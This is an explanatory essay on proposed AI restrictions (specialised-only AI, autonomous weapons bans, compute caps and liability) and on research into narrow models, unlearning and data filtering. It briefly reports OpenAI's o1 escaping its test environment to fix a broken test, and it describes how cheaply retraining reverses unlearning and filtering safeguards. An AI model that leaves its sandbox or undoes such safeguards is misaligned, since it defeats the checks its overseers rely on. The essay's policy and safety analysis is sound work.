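# Restricting AI to specialised purposes, banning AI weapons and capping computing power: the proposals and whether they can be enforced

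## The proposed restrictions and the reasoning behind them

Most regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) requires developers to test their products, label them or pay for the damage they do. Some proposals go further and forbid certain kinds of system or use outright. They would confine AI to specialised tasks, prohibit weapons that choose their own targets, stop machines from making decisions for people, limit the bodies and onboard computers of robots, or cap the computing power that goes into a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already prohibits some uses, but most of these restrictions exist only as drafts by researchers and campaigners.

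Remmelt Ellen, who coordinates AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting out in AI safety research, fitted nearly the whole package into four short bans in the forum post *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?*:

- a digital surveillance ban, under which no machine takes in data from people or the spaces they occupy unless they freely agree;
- a multi-job robot ban, under which no machine learns more than one job, and learns that one only if the workers consent;
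- an autonomous use ban, under which no machine acts on the places where people live unless local people have tested it and steer it;
- an excess hardware ban, under which no machine can process more than the data that people have selected for a defined use.

According to Ellen, AI needs data, work, uses and hardware to grow, and each ban would cut off one of these. Ellen first favoured laws against dangerous designs, but came to this scheme after meeting groups with their own grievances, such as artists who sue over their data and unions that bargain over automation. The bans are long-term aims, and nobody could enforce them as worded. For instance, Ellen does not define a job function, and the second ban, read literally, outlaws every general-purpose chatbot, since a single model translates, writes programs and drafts letters. The first ban is mostly a matter for privacy law. Narrower and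 more careful versions of the other three appear in the work of larger organisations.

### Who proposes what

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training of their most powerful models for six months. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls for hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, with heavier liability for the riskiest systems. The institute also runs a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which has 5,218 signatories, and in 2026 it published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which calls for people to choose how and whether to delegate decisions to machines.

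The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. Its model treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would prohibit large training runs, gather AI chips into monitored sites and ban research that makes AI more capable or more efficient. It has no article on weapons or robots, and it allows exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

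ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies lawmakers in Britain and the United States, has the same fear. Writing on its behalf, Miotti and Wasil (2023) made an early call for a global compute cap in *Taking control*. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI now asks each country to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit certain dangerous capabilities, including hacking and automated AI research, and license advanced AI development. A treaty would follow once enough countries had adopted these measures.

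RAND, an American policy research organisation, approaches the subject as a national security concern. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry that an attacker could hijack millions of robots. They suggest steering designers towards specialised machines with no more strength, movement or computing power than the task needs. They present most of these limits as options for policymakers to consider.

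Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of more than 300 non-governmental organisations, including Human Rights Watch. According to its *About Us* page, the campaign seeks meaningful human control over the use of force and a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons, a subject governments have discussed in Geneva for years. The campaign focuses on what a weapon does, regardless of the size of the AI model it uses.

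The proponents of these restrictions agree only in part. The RAND paper proposes banning armed, generally capable robots from civilian life but would leave armies room to have them, whereas Stop Killer Robots is concerned with military use. MIRI's limits on training could leave a small, cheap drone that selects its own victims unrestricted. MIRI would also worry a great deal about a giant model that never leaves a data centre, which would hardly concern Stop Killer Robots.

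### How developers train and run a model

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. Nearly all current AI instead uses neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input into an output. Training is the search for good weights. As Aguirre explains it, the computer runs an example through the network, scores the result, works out which small changes to the weights would improve the score, makes those changes and repeats this an enormous number of times. Shown a picture of a cat, the network assigns a probability to each possible label, and the adjustment makes "cat" a little more probable next time. A language model learns to predict text in this way, and developers then train it further on human preferences and particular tasks.

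Further training of an existing model matters for any legal limit. MIRI's draft counts any process that optimises a model's weights as a training run, including fine-tuning.

Inference is running the finished model, which takes a new round of computation for every answer. Since 2024 developers have also built models that do many rounds on one question before answering, which makes them better at science, mathematics and programming. Aguirre cites a test of doctoral-level science questions on which GPT-4o, which was not built this way, scored 56%, while OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 78% and 88%. A model's abilities therefore depend partly on how much computing its operator uses while it runs, which is why Aguirre would cap inference as well as training.

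The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Aguirre estimates that training models like those in the GPT series takes about 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, where 10<sup>25</sup> is a one followed by 25 zeros. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, is rated at 990 trillion FLOP per second (FLOP/s). At that speed, one chip would need some 320 years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations and ten thousand chips would need about twelve days, though in practice chips run below their rated speed. A limit on training usually applies to the total number of FLOP. For inference, Aguirre proposes a limit on FLOP/s, because a model that runs very fast can act faster than people can follow.

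### Capability, generality and autonomy

The amount of computing a system uses describes how it was made, but the harms that worry these authors come from what it can do. Aguirre separates three properties that matter here. Capability, which Aguirre calls intelligence, is how well a system performs mental tasks. Generality is how many different tasks it can take on. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving each step.

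Aguirre regards AI systems as least troublesome when they have only one of three properties: capability, generality or autonomy. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, is highly capable but can only play Go. A small language model is general, since it will attempt a poem or a tax question, but it does neither especially well and takes no action of its own. A bot that bids in online auctions is autonomous, because it spends money without asking, but it is neither highly capable nor general. Systems with two of the properties need more care. A self-driving car, for example, is capable and autonomous within one narrow job. In Aguirre's account, the gravest danger comes from systems that combine all three properties at a high level. Aguirre uses the term Tool AI for systems that avoid this combination and remain under human control.

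The three properties are harder to separate in a real product than in theory. Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable model that nobody can easily make autonomous. Making a model autonomous often requires no new training. A developer can wrap a language model in software that lets it search the web, run programs and continue from one step to the next, which turns a system that only answered questions into one that acts. Because the autonomy then depends on the surrounding software, an inspector who examined only the model's weights could miss it.

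### The argument in four premises

The proposals differ in their targets and share a line of argument:

1. Certain properties or uses of AI cause the gravest harm.
2. A rule can define those properties or uses.
3. Outsiders can observe whether people comply.
4. Somebody can stop those who do not.

Aguirre asks that the definition of any prohibited development be as crisp as possible and that verification and enforcement be practical. A restriction that fails to meet any one of these requirements fails as a prohibition, though it may survive as a norm that decent actors follow.

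The first premise covers several different harms. Aguirre and MIRI fear that people will lose control of superhuman systems. Vermeer and colleagues fear instead that robots will obey an attacker, perhaps after a single malicious software update. Stop Killer Robots objects to reducing people to data, and making weapons more accurate would not address that objection. Evidence for one of these harms does little to establish the others, so someone can consistently accept the case for a weapons ban and reject the case for a compute cap.

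The properties that make AI dangerous are seldom ones that a rule can easily capture. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test for. The draft therefore adds a presumption that any unauthorised development exceeding the treaty's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors can check the number of computing operations, so the draft uses that number as a proxy for the danger. Aguirre acknowledges that compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. A rule aimed at autonomy or generality would address the harm more directly but leave far more room for argument over who had broken it.

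Large-scale computing is the easiest activity to observe. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a companion text to MIRI's treaty, points to its expensive, energy-intensive facilities and to a chip supply chain in which some steps depend on a single company. Robots have no such bottleneck, and Vermeer and colleagues expect so many of them that inspections might not keep up. They add that a law-abiding manufacturer could still design a machine that meets the wording of a ban but defeats its purpose.

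The fourth premise looks hardest between states, because no government stands above them. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, doubts the common view that countries will always have reason to race whatever their rivals do. He imagines a government that puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If the rival is racing, the government has reason to race too. But if the risk falls to 10% when both go slowly, racing against a rival that is going slowly would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction in exchange for more influence over whatever world remained, and a sensible government might well decline. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a situation in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other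 to.

The percentages are illustrative, and Carlsmith grants a large exception, which is that a government that does not believe in the danger will race anyway. The 2025 paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes FLOP limits and chip tracking much like the draft treaty's, but concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

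Even if all four premises hold, a restriction can do more harm than good. Carlsmith worries most that international limits would concentrate power over AI in a few hands or give authoritarian states an advantage. Vermeer and colleagues find that few if any limits on robots would be free of economic cost, because the strength and dexterity that make a robot dangerous in an attacker's hands also make it useful to its owner.

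### Bans, licences, reporting duties and liability

Bans, licences, reporting duties and liability are often all called "regulation" in public debate, but they demand very different things of the state. A ban would make it illegal for a company to train a very large model. Under a licensing system, the company could start training once it had satisfied a regulator. Under a reporting duty, it could start as long as it gave the authorities certain facts. Under liability rules, it could start without asking anyone but would have to pay if the model did harm. A regulator who issues licences must be able to judge whether a system is safe, while one who enforces a numerical ban only has to establish that someone exceeded the limit.

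Real proposals mix them. In MIRI's draft, training above one threshold is prohibited, runs below a much lower one need no oversight, and for those in between a state must send the training code and an estimate of the FLOP to an international agency before work begins. The drafters call this reporting. But the agency can refuse the run if it does not get enough access to the data, and can order a pause later on, so in practice the duty works much like a licence. (If the agency says nothing for 30 days, that counts as approval.)

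ControlAI would require companies to show, before they run a system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. Carlsmith favours a similar domestic rule, under which a neutral third party would certify that a system meets at least the safety standard that governments now expect of nuclear power or commercial flight.

A ban can also resemble a licence if it allows development once certain conditions are met. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The declaration does not specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met.

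A regulator needs reported figures to tell who is near a cap, although reporting alone does not stop anyone from exceeding it. Aguirre proposes starting with quarterly good-faith estimates of the computation used and moving later to cryptographic proof. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, imposed a less detailed reporting requirement.

Liability requires the fewest new institutions in advance, since courts already exist. Ordinarily a victim has to prove that the defendant was at fault. Under strict liability, the defendant pays however careful it was. The law already applies this standard to people who keep wild animals or transport explosives, and Aguirre would extend it to AI that combines high capability, generality and autonomy. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if it expects to be around to pay and someone is left able to sue. Neither is certain for the largest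 risks. Aguirre accepts that liability is unsuited to preventing them, and would also let judges order a company to halt dangerous work before any damage occurs.

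## What counts as a specialised purpose

Proposals to confine AI to specialised tasks use "specialised" in three ways. The word can mean that a system is able to do only one thing, such as play chess; that its maker intends it for one thing, whatever else it can do; or that the authorities permit it to do only one thing. A general chatbot that a hospital installs to answer patients' questions could be specialised by intention and by permission but still be able to write a computer virus.

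An inspector's job depends on whether "specialised" refers to what a system can do, what it is intended to do or what it is permitted to do. If the rule is about ability, somebody has to show through testing that the system cannot do other things, which is hard. If it is about intention, an official can read the manual and the advertising. If it is about permission, the official has to watch what customers do with the model, because the rule leaves it as capable as before.

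Ellen's ban on machines that learn more than one job limits ability, as does the RAND suggestion that robots should have no more strength or computing power than their task needs. The EU's AI Act relies mostly on intention, while MIRI's draft treaty relies on permission. Aguirre's scheme is mainly about ability, though one of its definitions also refers to intention.

### Aguirre's safe harbours

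Aguirre defines narrow AI as AI that developers deliberately train for one task or a small set of tasks, and that needs retraining before it can do anything new. He also defines it by how predictable its range of abilities is. A top chess program makes moves that no person could have foreseen, but it does nothing except play chess. The range of things a general model can do may surprise its developers. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text, and it acquired many abilities that they had neither predicted nor intended.

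Aguirre counts language models as general, though some people call them narrow because they are trained on a single task, predicting words. He argues that predicting text well takes so many different skills that training on this one task produces a general system. So a regulator cannot establish that a model is narrow just by looking at the task it was trained on.

The chapter *How to not build AGI* turns these ideas into law. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Aguirre takes to mean AI that performs essentially all mental tasks at least as well as top human experts. The heaviest liability falls on systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy, the combination that Aguirre fears most. The scheme works as follows:

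1. Anyone who creates or hosts a system with all three properties faces strict liability by default. End users do not.
2. The liability is also joint and several. All the companies responsible for the system are liable, and they have to settle among themselves who pays what share. Executives and board members are personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.
3. A developer can return to ordinary, fault-based liability by showing that the system is weak, narrow or passive. Any one of these is enough. Aguirre calls this a safe harbour.
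4. To claim it, the developer writes a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system meets the standard, and an agency or an accredited auditor has to approve it.

A developer can also qualify for the safe harbour by guaranteeing that the system is safe and controllable, or by staying well below the caps on computing. In the second case, the developer only has to supply credible estimates of the computation.

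Aguirre expects regulation to take over from liability eventually, with duties increasing as a system has more of the properties. Developers would need no permission to train a system strong in one property. For a system strong in two, they would have to register with a national authority and pass independent audits before release. For a system strong in all three, the authority would have to approve a safety plan before training began, and the finished system would need, among other things, an off-switch that nobody could remove.

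Much depends on the definitions of weak, narrow and passive. Aguirre's appendix on liability defines a weak system, roughly, as one that performs below human experts "at the tasks for which it is intended". That wording would let a model sold for medical advice count as weak if it were mediocre at giving that advice, even if it were superb at programming. The appendix on regulation has a better test, based on the tasks the model performs best, and the liability rule would need to use the same one.

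A narrow system is one that its developer specifically designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited scope. The definition of passive is the strictest. A passive system must have very little ability to take actions or carry out complex tasks without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification". That condition covers agent software, because wrapping a model in it is a modest modification. Aguirre gives GPT-4 as an example of a model without strong autonomy. In 2023, however, programmers built AutoGPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it set itself subtasks and attempted them. AutoGPT often got stuck, so the classification was defensible. The same wrapper would work better around a stronger model, and a model that an auditor classifies as passive could lose that status when somebody writes better agent software for it.

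### Intention in the EU and permission in MIRI's treaty

The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It places the heaviest duties on systems for listed purposes, such as choosing between job applicants or judging who can get credit. Product safety law usually works this way, and the approach suits a product with one use. A program that ranks job applicants has an obvious purpose, so the regulator can ask whether it ranks them fairly.

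The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, with no separate rules for general-purpose models. Language models fitted the scheme badly, because their providers could truthfully say that the models had no particular purpose, and the companies that built products on them often knew little about how they worked. During the negotiations, lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however their providers place them on the market. Providers must document these models, with exceptions for some open models, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk.

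The final EU AI Act regulates finished systems according to their intended purpose and the underlying models according to their capabilities. It does not restrict anyone to specialised AI. Aguirre complains that it exempts military AI and does nothing to prevent the development of AGI or superintelligence, as opposed to their deployment in the EU. That description is fair, though a law about products on the European market was unlikely to do more.

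MIRI's draft treaty hardly needs a definition of specialised AI, because it restricts training by the amount of computation and lets officials make exceptions. Article IV, *AI Training*, allows the international agency that polices the treaty to authorise "carveouts" for activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. Two thirds of the agency's Executive Council must agree, and the Director-General must deem the activity safe. A carveout can allow a training run above the treaty's limit under the agency's oversight, or create a presumption that the agency will approve a smaller one.

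This has the advantage that nobody has to define in advance what makes a driving system narrow. But the article does not require a model trained under a carve-out to be incapable of other tasks. A laboratory could propose a huge general model on the ground that it would be excellent at medicine, and the only obstacle would be the judgment of the council and the Director-General. The treaty also leaves very small training runs without oversight, so someone could later use one to retrain an approved medical model for another purpose without permission, unless the agency had attached conditions to the carve-out.

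### Four test cases

The table shows roughly where each approach would put four systems.

| System | Aguirre | EU AI Act | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Narrow, so no enhanced liability; existing car regulation continues | Mostly left to vehicle-approval law | Named as a candidate for a carve-out |
| Chess engine | Narrow | No special duties | No oversight if training is small enough |
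| Coding assistant | Listed as Tool AI, but a current one may have all three properties | Separate duties for the general-purpose model underneath | No carve-out named |
| General model used only for medical advice | Not narrow; safe harbour only if weak, passive or provably safe | Depends on the purpose the provider states; the model underneath has its own duties | Possible carve-out as medical technology |

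A self-driving car has one job but is highly autonomous, so a system can be narrow without being passive. The car is still hard to classify as specialised, because driving takes more general knowledge than the job description suggests. In a footnote to *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build in place of AGI, Aguirre observes that fairly small AI systems can drive fairly reliably, but that a task this safety-critical needs a level of reliability that takes extensive knowledge of the real world. If developers supply that knowledge by putting a general model of images and language in the car, its software will be capable of many tasks besides driving, even though the car is used only to drive.

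DeepMind's MuZero learned chess, Go and a range of video games without being told the rules, and Aguirre classes it as strong in generality. But it needed a separate training run for each game, so the copy that plays chess plays only chess. Aguirre's own criterion is that narrow AI needs retraining for new tasks, which makes each trained copy narrow and only the training method general. No one proposes to ban chess engines, but the distinction would matter if a developer used one general method to build a narrow hacking system and a narrow trading system, and a regulator had to decide whether the method counted as specialised.

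Coding assistants are the least convincing example of a specialised system. Aguirre's essay of March 2025 lists advanced coding assistants as Tool AI, and they are intended for a specialised purpose, but most of them are general language models with tools for editing files and running programs. Aguirre also counts a system as autonomous if somebody could easily make it so, which means that a capable coding assistant has all three dangerous properties. Building a model that could only program would not help much, because its programs could send emails, trade shares or control a machine. Software development also includes AI research. MIRI's treaty would prohibit some of that research, and ControlAI would not let machines do AI research on their own.

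In the medical case, the hospital has narrowed how the model is used, but the model's abilities remain broad. The hospital can instruct the model to refuse unrelated questions and record every conversation to check that it does. This may be enough to guard against bad medical advice or leaks of patients' records, but it does little about the risk that somebody steals the model or that the developer sells it elsewhere for other purposes. Aguirre proposes that regulators assume people will remove any safeguard they can from a widely available model, and give no exemption to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A hospital's instruction to the model is among the easiest safeguards to remove. It would take experiments to find out whether developers can instead train a useful medical model that lacks the other abilities.

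### A general model doing specialists' work

Protein design used to be a clear example of work for specialised AI. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which showed general language models designing proteins with reasoning and ordinary computer code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 proposed shapes for minibinders, very small proteins that bind to a chosen spot on another protein. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the designs, which targeted five human proteins, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that 18 of the 35 were for a single target and only one was for the hardest target.

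Three specialised models still did part of the work. SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids for GPT-6.2's shapes, and Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 selected which designs to make. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), compared the 10.9% with the 19% that the specialised design model RFdiffusion achieved in its original paper. These were separate experiments, so the comparison is rough.

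Scores on computer tests vary widely by task. On MotifBench, which tests designing a protein around a required structural feature, an internal OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs and RFdiffusion with 27.8%, as 凤凰网 also reported. Faisal gives two further comparisons. In predicting how a small molecule fits against a protein, GPT-6.2 scored 93% on one test, while the specialised DiffDock-L scored 50%. In predicting a protein's whole shape from its sequence, OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while ESMFold2 averaged 0.93. OpenAI cautions that memorisation may have raised some of its models' scores, because the structures in the tests were public.

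In May, the research organisation Biohub (2026) openly released ESMFold2 and a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Biohub's models also design binders that work in the laboratory. A society that allowed only narrow models would therefore keep automated protein design and the best structure prediction, but would do somewhat worse at tasks such as fitting molecules to proteins. That loss is moderate for now but could grow quickly, since the general models do this work without having been built for biology.

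The case also shows that a system can be specialised in purpose but not in ability. In the experiment, GPT-6.2 was intended as a protein-design tool, but it was the same general model that drafts letters and writes programs. An exemption for protein design would cover it if defined by purpose but not if defined by ability.

Narrow AI systems for biology can also be dangerous. Aguirre grants that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. This bears on the first of the four premises, that certain properties cause the gravest harm. Narrowness may reduce the risk of people losing control of a system, but it offers little protection against someone using a virology system to produce a pathogen.

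### Whether narrow AI would be enough

In *Engineering the future* Aguirre argues that people could have almost everything they want from AI without AGI. Many of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech or predict the shapes of proteins, are already narrow and need little computation. DeepMind's protein model, AlphaFold, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. The world also has plenty of physicists and biologists, who could work faster with better tools and do not need AI to replace them. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive, which he calls "a real cost", but argues that humanity can still build AGI later if it finds a safe way, while it cannot undo a catastrophe.

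The argument for waiting is strong if the risk of catastrophe is substantial, but it is weaker for people who are ill now, because they will not live to receive the benefits.

Aguirre's claim is also about Tool AI, a much wider category than narrow AI. Tool AI includes general models that only answer questions, and general models of roughly human ability. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size, with further refinement, could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth. Because those models are general, someone who wanted to permit only narrow systems could not count those gains and would have to make the case from systems like AlphaFold alone.

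One objection to restricting AI to specialised purposes is that general models may be cheaper and better. A company with one general model can sell it to lawyers, chemists and programmers, while a company limited to narrow systems has to gather data and train a new model for each trade. Aguirre points out that developers are already moving towards smaller, specialised models because large ones are expensive to run. But many of these smaller models are distilled, meaning that developers trained them on the output of a larger one. If a rule forbade large general models, developers could not make small specialised ones this way.

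Aguirre also suggests a compromise in which half of a fixed computing budget goes to general training and half to making the model superb at a narrow range of tasks. This might well preserve most of the benefits, but the result would be a general model with a speciality, which would not count as narrow under the liability scheme's definition. The objection about cost casts doubt on whether the restriction meets the further condition of doing more good than harm, though it undermines none of the four premises. The cost also makes enforcement harder, because there is more money to be made by breaking the rule.

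The other main objection is that tools can turn into agents. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route but leaves the driving to the user. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, argues that such tools will lose out to agents for economic and technical reasons.

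The economic reason is that people want a task done, and value advice only as a means to that. Requiring a person to approve every step also slows the process down. Branwen gives the example of a share-trading program in which a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, so speeding up the program can never make the whole process more than twice as fast. The quality of the human contribution can also decline. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

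The technical reason is that a system learns better when it can act. It can choose which examples to study, look things up, run experiments and spend more effort on hard cases. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, and became superhuman only after it played against itself. Branwen adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can decline to act when action would not help. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

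The technical argument is less damaging to Aguirre than it first appears, because much of the "agency" in Branwen's examples takes place during training or inside a single calculation. AlphaGo learned by acting within a game, but the finished program could only play Go. A law that limited what finished systems may do without approval would still allow this kind of agency. The economic argument is harder to answer, though some disagree with it. In a 2019 report on Branwen's own reading list, Eric Drexler argues that narrow tools will win in the market.

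*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to MIRI's book on superintelligence, goes further and argues that engineers cannot make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If MIRI is right, the problem is with the second premise, that a rule can define the dangerous property. Lawmakers could write a clear definition of "passive" and find that no highly capable general model met it. Branwen's economic argument mostly challenges the fourth premise, because someone would have to restrain companies and armies that gain from removing the human.

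Aguirre does not answer Branwen directly, and concedes much of the point about capable general models. *Engineering the future* suggests training "myopic" systems that are deliberately poor at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Aguirre would also combine limited components into larger systems that people can follow and control. Each part would stay well short of AGI, and only the whole would be both general and highly capable. An auditor would then have to examine the whole, since certifying each part would reveal little about what the parts could do together.

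Aguirre answers the economic argument with the liability scheme. If the market rewards autonomy, the law can make it expensive, at least when it is combined with high capability and generality. Branwen allows that regulation may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the economic pressure to continue. A company that hoped to earn more from an agent than it would pay in damages would still have reason to build one, so Aguirre backs up the liability rules with hard caps on computing power.

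## Building narrow models and checking how AI is used

Machine-learning researchers have begun to test whether developers can build strong models that lack unwanted abilities. The less developers can do this, the more restricting AI to specialised purposes has to rely on monitoring how people use it.

### Why some narrow skills need broad training

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) examines the obstacles to making models that are strong at only one thing, and its results are mixed. All three researchers worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so they had some reason to hope that making such models would be easy.

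They trained small neural networks on an artificial puzzle. Each input is a string of 68 ones and zeros. The first four digits are switches, and each controls its own group of four digits among the other 64. When one switch is on, the network has to determine whether its group contains an odd or even number of ones. When all four are on, the network has to do this for the sixteen digits in the four groups combined.

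The narrow skill is answering the hard, sixteen-digit question. Of forty networks trained on a mixture of that question and four easy ones, 27 learned to answer it within two billion examples. Most of those 27 needed fewer than 200 million. A further forty networks trained on the hard question alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

This is probably because the easy questions are steps towards the hard one. A network that can classify each group of four only has to combine four answers, because the total is odd exactly when an odd number of the groups are odd. Without those steps, it has to pick out the right sixteen digits from 64 all at once. Networks with two hidden layers, where the second can combine what the first has computed, also learned faster and somewhat more reliably than networks with one.

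Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle fairly contrived and do not know how strong the effect is in real work. They point out that nobody has to train a self-driving car on a broad collection of text. But where the effect holds, a law that restricted training data to one trade would prevent the skill from developing. The developer would have to train a general model first and narrow it afterwards, and an inspector would then have to check what happened to the general model.

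### Cutting a skill out of a general model

Narrowing a model by deleting parts of its network is harder when wanted and unwanted skills share those parts. Michaud and colleagues tested this with networks that had learned two unrelated families of puzzles. They pruned each network, deleting first the neurons that mattered least to the family they wanted to keep. Even after they had deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted one. The two skills were more entangled in some networks than in others, even when the networks differed only in their random starting point and width.

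One remedy that worked on the puzzles was to give a network extra training on the wanted family, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero. The researchers could then prune the network harder, and retraining no longer recovered the unwanted skill.

They also compared pruning with two other ways to get a small specialised model: training one from scratch, and distilling one from a large model. The first test was recognising handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning a larger network to a given size needed less data than either alternative. Pruning also met the target with smaller networks, while the other methods could not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

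The second test used language models, with predicting Python code as the narrow task. Pruning Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and then retraining it on Python took much less data than the alternatives to reach the same quality at the same size. Oddly, the choice of which parts to remove hardly mattered. When a carefully pruned version had regained the original's prediction error of about 1.3, a randomly pruned one had reached 1.301. The careful pruning had evidently not isolated a separate "Python part" of the network.

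The paper describes its pruning method as simple and its language-model settings as probably not the best available. The researchers did not test the digit and Python models on anything outside the narrow task. They therefore showed that pruning makes a smaller Python model, but not that the smaller model had lost its other abilities, which a regulator would want to know. Pruning, like distillation, also needs a general model to start from.

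### Withholding or removing one subject

Other researchers keep the model general but try to exclude knowledge of a single dangerous subject, mainly through unlearning or data filtering. Unlearning suppresses that knowledge in a finished model through further training, while data filtering leaves the subject out of the training data.

Unlearning tends not to last. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), a common unlearning method cut the score of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, from 64.8% to 38.9% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would earn 25%. After 25 steps of retraining, the score was back at 61.0%. The paper's own method did better, but the score still reached 58.4% after 100 steps. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that even training on an unrelated, harmless task can undo unlearning.

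Filtering the training data holds up better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dual-use biology, which can serve medicine or weapons, and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents without visibly harming unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use the missing information if a prompt supplied it, so a search engine could give a filtered model some of what the filter removed.

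Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered training data more finely, by removing individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. It did about as well as guessing on two medical exams but was only slightly worse at biology, which suggests that filtering can remove one subject while leaving a related one mostly intact.

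Some abilities are probably too intertwined to separate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives attacking and defending computers as a possible example, and lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data. Filters also mislabel some documents. To deal with this, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, confined a subject to a reserved part of the network during training and then deleted that part. Undoing this took seven times as much retraining as undoing a standard unlearning method, and about as much as undoing strict filtering. The method used 6% more computation, and the researchers tried it only on small models.

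The strongest relative result so far comes from Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*. They filtered out medical documents and, during training, also regularly pushed the model away from predicting a sample of them. A model of about a billion parameters then needed 20 times as much retraining as a merely filtered one before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. In absolute terms, though, that was 2.09 million tokens against 0.10 million, and 2.09 million is about a hundredth of one per cent of what the model had originally trained on. (These studies set different targets for recovery, so their token counts are not comparable with each other.)

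In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone with suitable data and the skill to use it. Several of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They also trained protein models, which are narrow by any definition, without viral proteins. This made the models worse at viral proteins and barely affected their other work, but retraining restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of chip time.

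Filtering is therefore worth doing. It will stop people who do not know how to retrain a model or cannot get the data, but not a competent laboratory that has the weights. Filtering is more useful when the model stays on its developer's servers, because customers can then retrain it only if the developer lets them.

*Position* (2026) adds a political objection, arguing that methods for controlling what a model can say, including filtering, are equally useful to a censor. It grants that filtering is the hardest of these methods to misuse, because only a well-resourced actor can retrain a large model from scratch.

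Each of these experiments removed one subject and kept everything else, so none produced a specialised model in the sense that Aguirre's safe harbour requires. A model that could only read medical scans would have to lose every other subject, and the puzzle results give some reason to expect that to be harder.

### Who can see how a model is used

If the model stays general-purpose, the rule has to limit how it is used, and somebody has to observe that use. Four parties can do this.

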